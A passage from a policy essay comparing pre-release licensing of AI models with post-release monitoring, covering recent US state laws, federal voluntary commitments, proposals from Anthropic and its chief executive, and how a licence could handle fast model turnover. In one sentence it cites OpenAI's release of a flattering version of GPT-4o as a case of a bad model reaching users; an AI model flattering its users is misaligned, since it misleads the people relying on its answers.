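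A larger problem, however, is that monitoring works only for harms with the four properties. A company can monitor medical advice and correct it, but monitoring cannot undo an epidemic. Lawsuits are also inadequate for a catastrophe on that scale because no developer could pay the damages, and *Safe before sale* adds that private insurance is not suited to such risks either.

A regulator that can refuse approval also gets evidence that monitoring alone might not produce. Carpenter points out that drug companies run more experiments because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set themselves. A developer that can release a model without permission has less reason to look for problems that might delay the release.

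The two approaches can also work together, because a regulator can test before release how well a company responds to faults. It could plant a harmless fault in a trial version and require the company to notice it within a day and restore the previous version within another day. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, so this standard is realistic. The drill would check the part of the company's promise that the regulator can observe in advance, though it would not show that the model was safe.

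### American law and politics in December 2026

American states have so far required AI developers to disclose information rather than obtain approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will also have to publish frameworks, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

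None of these duties requires a developer to show a regulator that a model has reached a set level of safety before release, so the law sets no threshold that expected improvement could count towards. The developer chooses its own threshold in its framework and could count future corrections towards it. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework would have no reason to object.

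The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. These commitments are a form of safety management and don't set a release threshold either.

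In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. His plan would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The blocking power could act as a threshold for training, though not for release, if the law defined how much risk was too much. That definition would also determine whether a promised correction could count.

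Unlike a licence for public release, the waiting period has the advantage of covering use inside the company. It is long enough to find common failures, but not harms that take as long to appear as those of Vioxx. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a fair concern about any scheme that small companies would struggle to afford, but it is no reason to think the tests are unnecessary.

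Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would change.

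Under such a rule, a developer would not have to meet any threshold before release. It could still use expected improvement in its defense, by telling the court that a correction would arrive before the danger became imminent. The government would then have to disprove a forecast about a system that the developer understood much better.

### What a licence would cover

Licensing each version of a model separately, as the FDA does with drugs, would be clear but slow. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers released a new generation every one to two years. If a model is now replaced after six months and each stage of a staged licence lasts two months, the model will reach only its third stage before its successor arrives. If 1% of users have access in the first stage and that share doubles at each stage, no more than 4% of users would ever have access to the model.

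Letting the successor start at a later stage would be faster, but it is risky when the successor is more capable, because the old record contains no evidence about the new abilities.

A licence could instead attach to the company, an option that Anderljung and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The company would keep its licence as long as it tested its models properly, reported incidents and could withdraw a model quickly. This suits frequent updates, but a careful company can still release a bad model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Every new model would therefore also have to meet release thresholds for the most severe harms.

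Some risks depend mainly on how people use the model. *Safe before sale* proposes that a model already approved for general use should need a second approval before it is put to a critical use, such as helping an energy company run a power grid. The energy regulator's task would be easier because the model would already have passed the general tests.

Whatever the licence covers, it must specify which tools and permissions the model may have. The same model becomes more dangerous when its developer connects it to the internet or lets it spend money. Its risk can also rise when the developer changes nothing, because outsiders discover ways to get more out of it. Forecasts of improvement leave out this possibility, and it is why Anderljung and colleagues want regular reassessment.

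Frequent replacement of models also makes it easy for developers to avoid studies they have promised to do. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI model would have been replaced long before then, and its developer could say that the study no longer mattered. A licence should require the company to finish the study on the successor, unless it can show that the successor does not share the risk.

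But the fast turnover gives the regulator an advantage too. Carpenter notes that even a profitable drug company behaves well towards the FDA because its future income depends on approval of its next products. An AI developer would need approval far more often. A regulator unwilling to withdraw a model used by millions of people could still refuse to license the next one until the company had kept its promises about the current one.
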